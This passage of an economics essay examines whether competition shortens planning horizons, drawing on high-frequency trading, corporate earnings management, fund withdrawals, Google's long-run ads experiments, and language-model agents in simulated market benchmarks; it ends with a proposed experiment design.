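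The race continued in autumn 2026. In October, the Chicago futures exchange CME found faster round-trip times when it tested its trading system in the cloud, Bulusu (2026) reports in *CME achieves ultra-low latency in Globex cloud migration test*. That month, industry executives urged exchanges to pay more attention to how well their systems handle growing volumes, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Exchanges warned against relying on headline latency figures*. In November, International Banker described trading within nanoseconds as the norm and flash crashes as regular.

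### Fast programs and patient firms

High-frequency trading firms have to spend heavily for years before the microseconds they save pay off. A firm that gave little weight to the future would never have joined this race, so high-frequency trading does not prove that competition makes machines short-sighted.

If a microwave link costs $10 million and earns $4 million at the end of each of the next four years, a firm with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 values those earnings at $14.1 million and builds the link. A firm with a factor below about 0.82 doesn't build it, because it values the same earnings at less than $10 million.

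Rivals can still shorten the horizon of such an investment. Microwave links had made Spread Networks' cable obsolete by 2013, three years after it opened. If there is a 30% chance each year that a faster link makes this one worthless, the firm should value the earnings as if its discount factor were 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 instead of 0.95, which makes them worth only $6.4 million. The patient firm then shouldn't build either, unless it would lose existing business by staying out.

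The sniping program may contain little more than a rule to buy the fund when the futures price jumps. Making the program more patient wouldn't change what it does, because the opportunity lasts only seven milliseconds. In the first section's terms, competition has changed how fast the program acts and the value of waiting, but the weight it puts on later rewards doesn't affect what it does.

The race limits how much a program can work out before it acts. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes only 27 cycles in nine nanoseconds, too few to search through possible futures. Global Trading notes that neural networks can be too slow for the fastest part of a trading system. Budish and colleagues add that checking for errors also takes time, so firms have a reason to sacrifice reliability for speed. This limit comes closest to the idea that competition shortens planning,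 but it applies to the single reaction rather than the whole system, because a firm can do its analysis beforehand on slower hardware and load the result into the fast chip.

A single program can combine speed and patience. International Banker describes algorithms that traditional buy-and-hold investors use to carry out large orders. The algorithms cut an order into small pieces and scatter them at random over many trading platforms so that fast traders don't notice it. Each piece moves at high speed, but the program spreads its trades over time for the same reason that Kyle's insider did.

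### Batch auctions

If the race happens because exchanges process orders one at a time, exchanges could stop it by processing orders in batches. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, without showing them to anyone, and then processes them together at a single price. The 2013 version of their paper suggests one auction per second, while the published version gives a tenth of a second as an example interval.

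Suppose a firm is offering a fund for $100.00 when a price jump in Chicago raises its value to $100.10. On a continuous exchange, the first sniper buys at $100.00 and gains ten cents. In a batch auction, the firm usually has time to withdraw the offer before the interval ends. If it doesn't, several snipers bid in the same auction, where being first doesn't help. They have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $100.10, so the firm loses little or nothing.

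A small speed advantage still matters if news arrives just before the interval closes. A trader who is one millisecond faster benefits only from news in the last millisecond, which is 1% of a 100-millisecond interval and 0.1% of a one-second interval. Firms would therefore have much less reason to pay for that millisecond. The auction removes the penalty for being slightly late without making anyone more patient, much as binding plans did in the fish war.

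Rain and snow weaken the microwave signals that the fastest firms use, so a storm between Chicago and New York temporarily removes their advantage. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that during these disruptions, trading costs fell and firms posting offers lost less to better-informed traders. This supports the view that differences in speed cost investors money, but it doesn't test batch auctions, because trading remained continuous throughout.

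Taiwan's stock exchange ran its market on batch auctions, most recently every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Cboe's European exchange holds auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its continuous market. Both cases show that batch auctions are practical. It is less clear from them whether the auctions would end the race, because in Europe the same shares also trade continuously, and fast firms can still react to price changes there.

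### Speed bumps and objections

A *speed bump* is a deliberate delay, and its effect depends on which messages the exchange delays. If it delays every order and cancellation by the same amount, the fastest message still arrives first. The US exchange IEX avoids this problem by delaying incoming messages by 350 microseconds while adjusting the prices of certain orders itself without delay, so the old prices are gone before snipers' orders arrive.

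Other speed bumps delay orders that accept an offer but let the firm that posted the offer cancel it immediately. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a random delay of this kind, lasting one to three milliseconds. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast firms on Alpha used the delay to withdraw offers after seeing trades on other exchanges. The firms posting offers on Alpha did better, but trading costs rose across the whole market.

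Critics object that such delays let a firm display a price and then withdraw it as soon as someone is likely to accept it. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar proposal from Cboe, saying Cboe had not shown that the delay would avoid unfair discrimination between traders. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators on whether or how to address latency arbitrage.

Haldane discussed a different remedy, a *minimum resting period* during which a firm can't cancel its offer. He expected this to make markets more resilient under stress but to widen spreads on average. Sniping is one reason spreads would widen, since a firm is certain to lose if its price becomes outdated before it can cancel the offer.

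A drawback of batch auctions is that investors have to wait for the next one, though a tenth of a second hardly matters to anyone who isn't racing. Much longer intervals could cause problems in other markets, such as options markets, where prices depend on the current share price. Budish and colleagues raise this concern about older proposals for only three auctions a day.

An exchange that switches alone also risks losing revenue. Exchanges sell co-location and fast data feeds, which are worth less to customers when tiny speed differences stop mattering, and the high-frequency firms that bring in much of the volume could trade elsewhere. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms profiting from the race have a strong incentive to keep the present system. According to Global Trading, regulators have licensed high-frequency traders, required emergency shut-off switches and allowed speed bumps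 on some exchanges, but trading has kept getting faster.

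## Being judged before long-run results arrive

Population-based training drops slow learners, but its agents get no information about the comparison and can't adapt to it. Company and fund managers, by contrast, usually know when others will judge them. If the judgement comes before a long-term plan shows results, they may choose a worse plan that looks good sooner, even if they care about the distant future.

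### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

A company can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that would have paid off later. Investors easily notice some of these cuts, such as a cancelled factory, but others look like ordinary savings, such as assigning fewer staff to look after clients. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, treats hidden cuts as a way of borrowing from next year's earnings at a bad interest rate. He shows that managers will do this even if investors correctly expect it.

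In his model, earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and investors see only the total. So when reported earnings rise by $1, investors raise their forecast for every future year by a smaller amount, w. At an interest rate of r, this adds w/r to the value of the company's shares. Managers own shares and sell a fraction π of them each year.

Suppose a manager adds $1 to this year's earnings and thereby loses H dollars next year. Per share owned, the manager gains $1 in dividends and πw/r from selling at a higher price. The later loss falls only on the shares the manager keeps, so it counts as (1−π)H/(1+r). The manager goes on cutting until the two sides are equal, which gives

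H = (1 + r)/(1 − π) · (1 + πw/r).

H − 1 is the *hurdle rate*, the lowest return at which the manager will make a hidden investment. It should equal the interest rate, but it is higher whenever π is above zero. The table uses an interest rate of 10%.

| Shares sold each year, π | Weight on current earnings, w | Hurdle rate | As-if discount factor, 1/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 27% | 0.79 |
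| 5% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 47% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 83% | 0.55 |

Investors expect the inflated earnings and subtract the excess, so the share price is right on average. But a manager who stopped inflating earnings would lower the share price. Suppose investors expect a company to inflate its earnings by $1 million. If it reports honestly, they subtract $1 million anyway and conclude that business has got worse. With w = 0.2, they expect $200,000 less in every future year, and the company loses $2 million of its market value. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between managers and the stock market. Both would be better off if managers reported honestly and investors trusted them, but managers would then gain by deceiving investors.

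A monopolist with impatient shareholders would face the same problem, because the calculation includes no rival company. Competition affects the calculation through π, which Stein also interprets as the chance of a takeover that would force managers to sell their shares, or as the company's need to raise money by issuing new shares. Economists such as Jensen saw such pressure as useful because it stops managers from spending shareholders' money on pet projects. Stein accepts this benefit but doubts that investors can cut only the bad projects when they can't see everything managers do.

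The model also predicts that the pressure to cut research is greater in mature companies, where current earnings are a good guide to later ones. A biotechnology start-up's current losses reveal little about its future, so w is close to zero and cutting research would hardly raise its share price. The high share prices of loss-making start-ups are therefore poor evidence that mature companies can ignore short-term results.

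Stein describes one suggestive case. The chip maker Analog Devices invested in young technology companies through a subsidiary. Their losses didn't appear in Analog's own earnings until accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's spending on in-house research kept growing.

### Funds that lose clients before a bet pays off

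A fund manager whose investment is certain to pay off eventually can still run out of money first. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies funds that buy underpriced assets with money from clients who don't understand the strategy and judge the funds by past returns.

Their numerical example can be restated with a company whose true value, $100 million, will become known to everyone in two years. Pessimistic investors would price it at $70 million, but specialist funds spend $20 million on 22.2% of the shares, which raises the company's price to $90 million. A year later, the pessimists either recognise the true value or become gloomier and would price the company at only $60 million.

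If they become gloomier, the funds lose about 15% and their clients withdraw some of what is left. The funds have to sell shares until they own 21.4% of the company, whose price falls to $76.4 million. They are selling when they should be buying, because shares bought at this price would earn 31% by the following year, compared with 11% over two years at the original price. If clients had replaced the money lost, the price would have fallen only to $80 million.

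Funds that foresee this danger hold money back from the start. In the example, they invest everything at once if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%. At 50%, they invest only $17.4 million and keep the rest in reserve, so the company stays cheaper in the first year too.

After a loss, clients can't tell whether the manager had bad luck or lacks skill, so it is reasonable for them to move their money to a manager with better results. Competition between funds makes this easy. A fund can protect itself by *locking up* its clients' money for one to three years, but then the clients may be stuck with a bad manager. Shleifer and Vishny think this is why such contracts were uncommon.

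Later research suggests that lockups only partly solve this problem for hedge funds. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. Among funds that survive their first year, the estimate is 0.8 points. This fits Shleifer and Vishny's expectation that clients are quickest to leave young funds, whose managers have yet to prove their skill.

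The same pressure can affect which projects companies choose. In *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms* (1990), Shleifer and Vishny had already argued that betting against a wrong price is cheaper when the error will be short-lived, because the bet ties up money for less time. Investors therefore correct the prices of short-term assets more thoroughly than those of long-term ones. Managers who want to avoid a low share price then have a reason to choose projects that pay off soon.

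### Studying what other traders will soon know

Early judgement can also change what people try to find out. In the previous section, two insiders who knew the same secret competed away most of their profit. But a trader who has to sell early may need others to have the same information.

Suppose a company's value depends equally on its sales and on a patent, and each trader has time to study only one of them. Traders who can wait until the facts become public will split evenly between the two, since the less crowded subject is more profitable. If they must sell before then, a trader who is the only one to study the patent makes no profit, because no one else buys on the same information and pushes the price up. If many traders study sales, those whose orders go through first can profit when the later orders raise the price.

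Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) proved in *Herd on the Street* that traders with short horizons may all study the same thing, so that the price does not reflect information about what they neglect. If their horizons are short enough, they may even study something unrelated to the company's value. This is rational for each trader, because studying a neglected subject would pay only after they had sold.

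The model takes short horizons as given, but Froot and his co-authors suggest that one source is money managers' need to prove their skill to clients or bosses. The herding also depends on who buys when the first traders sell. It disappears if the buyers are informed investors who will hold the shares to the end, because those investors want to know about both sales and the patent. Froot and his co-authors expect it to return in a more realistic market, where the buyers would also have to sell early.

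### Measuring excess discounting in share prices

If investors discount the future too heavily, share prices should be low compared with the dividends the companies later pay. Haldane and Davies (2011) tested this in *The Short Long* with data on 624 companies from the main US and UK share indexes.

In the standard formula, a share is worth its expected dividends plus the price at which the investor can later sell it, discounted by an interest rate and a premium for the company's risk. Haldane and Davies multiply each payment t years away by a further xᵗ and estimate the x that best fits actual share prices. If x is 1, investors discount future payments no more than the standard formula implies.

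Suppose a project costs $60 and pays $10 a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 8.5%, the payments are worth $66 today, so the project is worthwhile. With x = 0.95, they seem to be worth only $52, and an investor would turn the project down.

Haldane and Davies estimated x at 1.00 for 1985–1994 and 0.94 for 1995–2004. At the same interest rate, a fall in x from 1.00 to 0.94 lowers the yearly discount factor from 0.92 to 0.87 and the effective horizon from about 13 years to 7.5. In the later decade, x was significantly below 1 in all seven industry groups. But when they estimated x separately for each of the twenty years, the average was 0.99, and their estimate for the whole period, 0.937, is slightly lower than the estimate for either half. The size of the effect evidently depends on how the years are combined.

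*Are financial markets 'short-termist'?*, a reply from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, objects that Haldane assumes savers want the same yearly return however long they invest. If they want a higher yearly return for a longer commitment, then a market that discounts distant payments more heavily reflects their preferences. The reply adds that changes to taxes, pensions and state benefits had made long-term saving less attractive.

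This objection is only partly right. Haldane and Davies let the risk-free interest rate vary with maturity, using the rates implied by government bonds, but they held each company's risk premium constant across maturities. If investors reasonably want a higher premium for more distant dividends, x could still fall below 1 without anyone being short-sighted. The policy changes are a weaker explanation, because they were British and 450 of the 624 companies were in the US index.

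Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, also found that US investors discounted companies more and more between 1980 and 2013, and that this held for individual companies over time. Neither study shows that competition caused the change.

### What short holding periods mean

A more familiar sign of impatience is how quickly investors sell. In his lecture *Get Shorty*, Haldane (2011) said that investors held the average US share for eight to ten years in 1940, but for only about six months by 2011. He suggested that short-term finance was driving out long-term finance. If enough investors buy whatever went up yesterday, prices can stay wrong until the patient investors, who buy shares when they are cheap, run out of money. In *Patience and Finance* (2010), he had argued that easy trading adds to the problem by tempting long-term investors to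 sell.

But analysts usually calculate the average holding period from trading volume, so high-frequency trading alone can pull it down. If investors hold 99% of a company's shares for ten years each, while the other 1% changes hands every trading day, the calculated average is less than five months.

Investors who sell quickly may still be thinking about the long run. In a 2016 draft of *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power*, Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang model large traders who keep receiving private information about a company's long-term growth. Each trader thinks their own information is better than the others believe it to be. If the information is precise and the traders disagree strongly, they trade a lot and hold shares only briefly, yet the price is very informative about long-term value. The version published in 2018 makes the point about high trading volume instead.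 The model shows that fast turnover is compatible with careful long-term analysis, but it can't show that real investors behave this way.

Short holding periods needn't make companies short-sighted either. In *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, Froot, Perold and Stein (1992) point out that if markets work perfectly, a good long-term investment raises the share price as soon as investors hear of it, so even someone who sells the next day gains. Short-sightedness can arise when investors can't recognise a good investment, as in Stein's model. Froot, Perold and Stein found circumstantial evidence of such an information gap, but stressed that it didn't show underinvestment itself.

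### Do listed companies invest too little?

Managers report sacrificing long-term value to satisfy investors. Haldane and Davies cite a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which more than three-quarters of 401 executives said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compares the actual investment of US companies listed on the stock market with that of similar private companies, whose few owners can see more of what managers do. The database of private companies covered around 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's summary, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. In *Get Shorty*, Haldane reports figures from a similar matched comparison, in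 which private companies invested about 2.5 times as much as listed ones and were about 3.5 times as responsive.

Listed and private companies may differ in ways that matching on size and industry doesn't capture. For instance, a company might go public after it has used up its best opportunities. But Asker and colleagues also found that the gap was largest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this when w is high, and a general difference between listed and private companies wouldn't obviously explain it.

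Kaplan (2017), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, is sceptical that American companies neglect the future. Critics have made this complaint for at least 35 years, and he argues that if they were right, the damage should be visible by now. He found little support for their predictions in corporate profits, company valuations, or investment and returns in venture capital and private equity. In a later version of the article (2018), he notes that profitability hasn't eroded over time.

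Both findings can be true, because Asker and colleagues compare two kinds of company, while Kaplan looks at the whole economy, where private companies and venture capital funds may take up the projects that listed companies pass over. High profits also don't prove that companies invest enough, since weak competition can raise profits too. Still, Kaplan's evidence makes it hard to believe that early judgement has severely damaged American business overall.

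Some short planning horizons are also justified. According to Marginal Revolution's *Is corporate thinking too short-term?* (2016), the average corporate asset lasts about six years in information technology, 11 in health care and 12 to 15 in consumer products. A software company that plans six years ahead may be planning as far ahead as is useful.

Better information may help when judgement comes too early. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) found in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* that companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved. Improvements in short-term information had the same effect on companies with short-term projects. Investors with a good early indication of long-run results can therefore encourage patience without waiting longer.

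### Google's long-run measure for ads

Google built such an indicator for its search ads. Online companies choose between versions of a product by *A/B testing*, in which some users get the current version, A, and others get a new one, B. If B does better over a few days or weeks, the company usually adopts it. A version that shows more ads tends to win because it immediately brings in more clicks. But users who keep seeing poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, which is known as *ads blindness*.

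Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately, while users' willingness to click eventually falls by 8%, with half of that fall in the first six weeks. A two-week test would show a gain of about 3%. The gain would be gone after eight weeks, and in the long run revenue would be about 3% lower than before.

Simply running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Seasonal changes and updates to the system can alter the immediate effect of the extra ads by more than the slow change in users' habits. The three Google researchers therefore separated the two effects by experiment:

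1. One group of users sees version B for about three months, while a control group sees version A.
2. Both groups then see the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier.
3. To follow the change as it happens, the researchers also show version B to a fresh set of users each day. These users normally see version A, so comparing them with the long-term B group on the same day reveals how far the latter's habits have shifted.

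In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click rose after good ads and fell after bad ones, moving gradually towards a new level. Hohnhold and O'Brien's paper on the work, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), measures quality by how relevant an ad is and how good its landing page is. Both can be measured quickly, so the researchers could build a model that predicts a change's long-term effect from short-term data. Google could then run short tests and still judge changes by their predicted long-term effect.

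In 2011, Google changed its ad-ranking formula to account for ads' long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they were assessing their own employer's decision.

The model had few data points to learn from, because each long-term study supplied only one, and it was much worse at predicting the effects of changes to the page's design. The experiments identified users by browser cookies, which many people delete, so the results could in principle have reflected the habits of people who don't. The researchers think this is unlikely, because it wouldn't explain why ad quality predicted the changes so well. The experiments also couldn't show how advertisers would react.

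Other platforms have adopted similar methods. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time in response to ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* that social media users are less sensitive to the number of ads than to having to pay, so platforms are probably still strongly tempted to add more ads.

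Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day, and small changes that each pass a short test could be harmful in combination. To check for this, it keeps a *holdout group* of users who see none of the changes, as Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined long-term effect, but only after the changes have gone live.

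## Language-model agents competing in simulated markets

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with weaker rivals to see whether a company would have invested more, which is impossible in a real market. In these simulations, language-model agents set prices, bid for work and choose how much to spend on the future.

### A market for jobs and skills

For *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built AI-Work, a simulated platform for freelance work. In each round, an agent can either bid for up to five jobs or give up that round's income to train one of its skills. The standard market runs for 100 rounds, with four skills and up to 16 jobs per round. Job budgets range from about $4 to $10, and an agent can win up to three jobs a round.

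Skill runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.4. Each round of training closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so one round raises a skill to 0.46 and ten rounds raise it to 0.79. Nobody can observe skill directly. Clients see an agent's reputation, which depends on the quality of its recent work and on a public test after each round of training. Apart from a small random element, clients prefer the bidder with the highest score:

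reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4.

Suppose an agent usually bids 80% of the budget. Cutting its bid to 60% raises its score by 12% but reduces its fee by a quarter on every job it wins. A 21% better reputation would raise the score by the same amount. If reputation rose as fast as skill, a beginner could gain that 21% with about two rounds of training and still bid 80%, but its score would rise later than with a price cut, which works immediately.

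Chiu and colleagues told the agents to maximise their total earnings and said that the game had a 1% chance of ending each round. Every run actually lasted 100 rounds, and they gave the warning to discourage purely short-sighted reasoning. Because the stated risk was constant, an agent that believed the warning would have an effective horizon of 100 rounds even near the end of the run.

### Publishing the winning prices

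In the standard version, bids are sealed, so agents never learn what their rivals charged. In the open version, the platform publishes the winning prices from the previous round, and agents can undercut them. A separate experiment kept bids sealed, but clients paid in proportion to the quality of the work instead of paying the agreed price in full.

Chiu and colleagues tested both changes under the standard rules and under nine variations, with five runs of each. The table shows the pooled results. Prices are fractions of the client's budget, and a dash marks an unreported figure.

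| | Sealed bids, flat fee | Published prices | Quality-linked pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning price, last 10 rounds | 0.71 | 0.61 | – |
| Rounds spent training, first 10 | 15.2% | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Rounds spent training, last 10 | 19.7% | 18.0% | 21.1% |
| Rounds spent training, whole run | 19.3% | 19.4% | 23.7% |
| Average client utility | 0.31 | – | 0.66 |

Publishing prices lowered the late winning bids in all ten versions. Human freelancers get into similar price wars, and their pay falls when platforms make bids public.

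The effect on training is much less certain. Chiu and colleagues conclude that open bidding crowds out training, but they caution that this response is weaker than the effect on prices and depends on how reputation works. According to their appendix, agents trained as often over whole runs with published prices as without them. In the last ten rounds, training fell in five of the ten versions, rose in three and stayed the same in two. Under the standard rules, it rose from 14.4% to 21.4%.

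Training dropped in the first ten rounds, when new skills have the longest time to pay off. Agents may therefore have put off training rather than given it up. However, in nine of the ten versions, the figures for the first and last ten rounds are all multiples of about 4.2%, or one twenty-fourth, so each probably rests on few decisions.

The training rate is also an imperfect measure of investment, because it appears to count only rounds in which an agent chose to train. An agent that bids and wins nothing automatically gets a round of training in the skill its first-choice job required. An agent that wants to train can therefore deliberately bid too high, and it gets the same improvement if it loses or a large fee if it wins. The training rate would miss this kind of investment.

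### How long clients remember

Changing the reputation rules seems to have affected training more than publishing prices did. Under the standard rules, each new score halves the weight of all earlier ones, so a reputation reflects roughly the last two scores. This is the effective-horizon formula applied to past scores, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Chiu and colleagues also tried keeping 70% or 85% of the weight, which makes a reputation reflect roughly the last three or seven scores.

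With sealed bids, agents trained in 17.9% of rounds under the standard rules, 31.7% with the medium memory and 32.5% with the longest. With either of the longer memories, publishing prices did not change how often agents trained in the last ten rounds. Chiu and colleagues suggest that when reputation lasts longer, training stays valuable even under fierce price competition. The results fit this explanation, but with five runs per version, they could be due to chance.

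### Paying for quality

Under a flat fee, an agent that does poor work still collects the full price, and the damage to its reputation hurts it only later. Quality-linked pay gives the agent part of the reward for skill at the time of the job, so even an agent that ignores its future reputation has an immediate reason to do good work.

Training rose from 19.3% to 23.7% of rounds on average, and it rose over the whole run in eight of the ten versions. Client utility roughly doubled, and it rose in every version. Chiu and colleagues attribute the higher utility to the extra training, but the extra training can explain only part of the increase. In a version that gave more weight to the average reputation of all agents, training fell from 25.0% to 19.2% under quality-linked pay, yet client utility rose from 0.30 to 0.67.

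### Planners who train less

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when instructed to think ahead. They prompted agents to judge their own abilities, study their rivals and make a long-term plan before each decision. They compared this prompt with two common prompting methods: chain-of-thought, in which the agent reasons step by step, and ReAct, in which it alternates between reasoning and acting. All the agents ran on GPT-5.

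| Prompt | Market share | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, rivals and planning | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Chain-of-thought | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| ReAct | 9.3% | 9.2% |

The agents with the planning prompt won the largest share of the market but trained the least. Chiu and colleagues tested each part of the prompt separately and in combination. The planning instructions added 2.7 percentage points of market share, compared with 3.0 for the instructions to study rivals and 4.6 for those on self-assessment.

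The planners trained more when it meant giving up little income. In one experiment with ten agents, the market went through three recessions of ten rounds each, during which few jobs appeared and each paid only $1. The jobs on offer were worth about $9 per agent per round at full budget in normal times but only about 16 cents in a recession, so an agent that skipped a round gave up almost no income. The planners trained in 25.3% of recession rounds, compared with 8.9% of normal rounds. ReAct agents also trained more in recessions, 14.0% compared with 2.3%. These rates varied a lot between runs, but in their written reasoning the planners described the recessions as a time to invest.

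Another experiment suddenly raised the pay for a low-paid skill and cut it for a well-paid one. ReAct agents shifted their training towards the newly valuable skill by 62 percentage points, and the planners by only 20. But the planners moved more of their bids to that skill and won a larger share of the market. When the planners kept losing to established rivals there, they went back to their old speciality. Heavy investment in skills was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent planned.

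### How a market can discourage investment and reward planning

A market can make training less profitable for every agent while still favouring agents that can tell when it is worthwhile. Suppose a round of training costs an agent $9 in lost income. With sealed bids, the new skill earns an extra $1 a round for the next 20 rounds, or $20 in total. With published prices, rivals undercut the agent, and the extra income falls to 40 cents a round, or $8 in total, which is less than the training cost.

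| | Cost of training | Later gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids | $9 | $20 | Train |
| Published prices | $9 | $8 | Bid |
| Published prices, recession | $0.16 | $8 | Train |

An agent that plans ahead stops training when the platform publishes prices and starts again in a recession. An agent that looks only at the current round never trains, and one that trains on a fixed schedule loses $1 each time it trains in normal conditions. The planner earns more than either, even though published prices lead it to invest less.

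In this example, publishing prices changes only how much an agent gains by waiting, while the planning prompt affects how carefully the agent looks ahead. Neither gives the agent a reason to put less weight on later rewards.

The planners' success also doesn't mean the whole market becomes more far-sighted. Market shares add up to 100%, so giving every agent the planning prompt couldn't raise the average share. If the agents all used it to undercut each other more skilfully, they could earn less in total.

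### CEO-Bench and a rival that copies

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a longer test in which one agent runs a simulated software start-up that begins with $1 million and no customers. For 500 days, the agent sets prices and decides how much to spend on advertising, research and support. Its score is the cash left at the end. Of the 16 models tested, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than $1 million, and none beat a simple program with fixed rules.

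CEO-Bench simulates competition with a formula, rather than another agent, that raises customers' expectations partly on a preset schedule and partly in response to the agent's own improvements. If the agent has raised its product's quality by 10 points in total, the response to those improvements raises expectations by 2 to 5 points, leaving an advantage of only 5 to 8 points. This resembles the fish war, where rivals take part of whatever a patient user leaves behind.

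An agent can protect its investment by improving the product for particular groups of customers, because the competitor copies these improvements more slowly. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget this way in its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, spent 11%. Better agents seem to choose investments that are harder to copy, but this comparison does not show that competition caused this, since all the models faced the same competitor.

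Chen and colleagues varied the competitor's strength for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They set the copied share to 10%, 20% or 30%, then removed the copying, and finally removed the competitor. The model generally ended with more cash against weaker competitors, and with much more when it had no competitor. But Chen and colleagues report this as a measure of difficulty and compare cash, not research spending.

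A company's cash balance isn't enough to determine how its agent's planning horizon changed, because the company could end up poorer whether it does less research or more. A stronger competitor could discourage research by copying more of it, or force the company to do more research just to keep its customers.

Chen and colleagues also cut the simulation from 500 days to 50, and every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with. They conclude that the models struggle even with short-term goals. This experiment changed the length of the simulation but left the competition the same. With only 50 days, even a patient agent should avoid research that takes longer than that to pay off. Finding out whether the models adjusted their horizons sensibly would require comparing their investments during the first 50 days of each version.

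The longer runs show signs of planning around a fixed end. Payments that customers would have made after day 500 did not count toward the score. GPT-5.6 Sol built a large customer base early in its best run, let it shrink to nothing by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week and finished with $12.6 million.

### CEO Arena and rivals that respond

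In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight companies, each run by a different language model, into one market for 500 days. The companies start with identical resources and sell the same three products. Every seven days, the agents can change their prices, advertising, stock, capacity and research spending. The largest research project costs $75,000 and typically takes 150 days.

Yan and colleagues measured one agent's effect on the others by replacing it with a program that follows fixed rules and rerunning the market. The other seven agents remained but could respond differently. The researchers did this for every agent in three random versions of the economy.

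Their accounts show that a change of rival can raise or lower another agent's investment:

| Agent | Rival that replaced the rule-based program | Agent's response | Change in agent's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Spent more on development and innovation | −$73,000 to −$340,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Spent $150,000 to $320,000 less on innovation | +$75,000 to +$293,000 |
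| Doubao Seed 1.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Followed the rival's price cuts | −$55,000 to −$151,000 |

Each response occurred in all three versions of the economy. Doubao sometimes went further than its rival. In one run it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's list prices on two products, then took off another $5 and $10. Most of Doubao's largest loss came from a difference in the value of unsold stock, so the price war doesn't explain all of its losses.

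Yan and colleagues treat these explanations as hypotheses. They looked closely at only four of the 56 possible pairs of agents, choosing those with relatively stable effects on final scores. The other six companies also adapted whenever one agent was replaced, so a change in research spending may have been a response to any of them.

The results also show that high spending on the future doesn't necessarily indicate patience or good planning. DeepSeek V4 Flash did better when it spent less on innovation. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro budgeted $75,000 a day for development and $63,450 a day for advertising. It went bankrupt three days later, before it could change either budget.

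GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average score, repeatedly cut unused capacity and excess stock. In one run it stopped reordering stock ten days before the end and sold what it had left. The score counts cash and unsold stock but not knowledge, capacity or unfinished projects. From about day 350, the largest research project would usually finish too late to earn anything, so even a perfectly patient agent should not start one.

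All of these runs had eight companies, so CEO Arena tests the effect of changing who the rivals are but not how many there are. Yan and colleagues describe CoffeeBench, another recent test, as placing a single coffee roaster among fixed types of background agents.

### The missing experiment

None of these three studies changes only the number or strength of an agent's rivals and then measures how much the agent invests in later rewards. AI-Work comes closest. Chiu and colleagues ran markets with 8 to 128 agents and increased the number of jobs roughly in proportion, but they reported earnings and inequality, not training. The records of those runs may already contain some evidence of how the number of agents affects training.

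A proper test would use the same model, instructions and kinds of jobs each time, and place the agent among 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15 rivals. It would need one version with a fixed number of jobs and another in which the number of jobs grows with the number of agents. In the first, each new rival reduces the agent's income, so the agent gives up less income by training, as workers do in a recession. Training might then increase even if competition made its later rewards less secure. In the second, income per agent stays about the same, so any change in training is easier to attribute to the rivals.

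The researchers could vary the strength of competition instead of the number of rivals by keeping one rival and changing only its skill or how far it undercuts the agent. The rival should follow a fixed program at first, so that the agent's choices don't alter the competition. Losing bidders shouldn't receive free training, and the agents should know the true rule for when the game ends.

The researchers would record how often the agent trains, when it trains and how far it cuts its prices. They would also calculate how much a fully patient agent should train against each set of rivals. They could occasionally offer the agent a choice that no rival can affect, such as $5 now or a guaranteed $8 in ten rounds. Together, these measurements would distinguish between explanations that predict the same training rate.

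| As rivals are added, training… | Choice of guaranteed payment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| falls as much as calculated | unchanged | Waiting has become less valuable |
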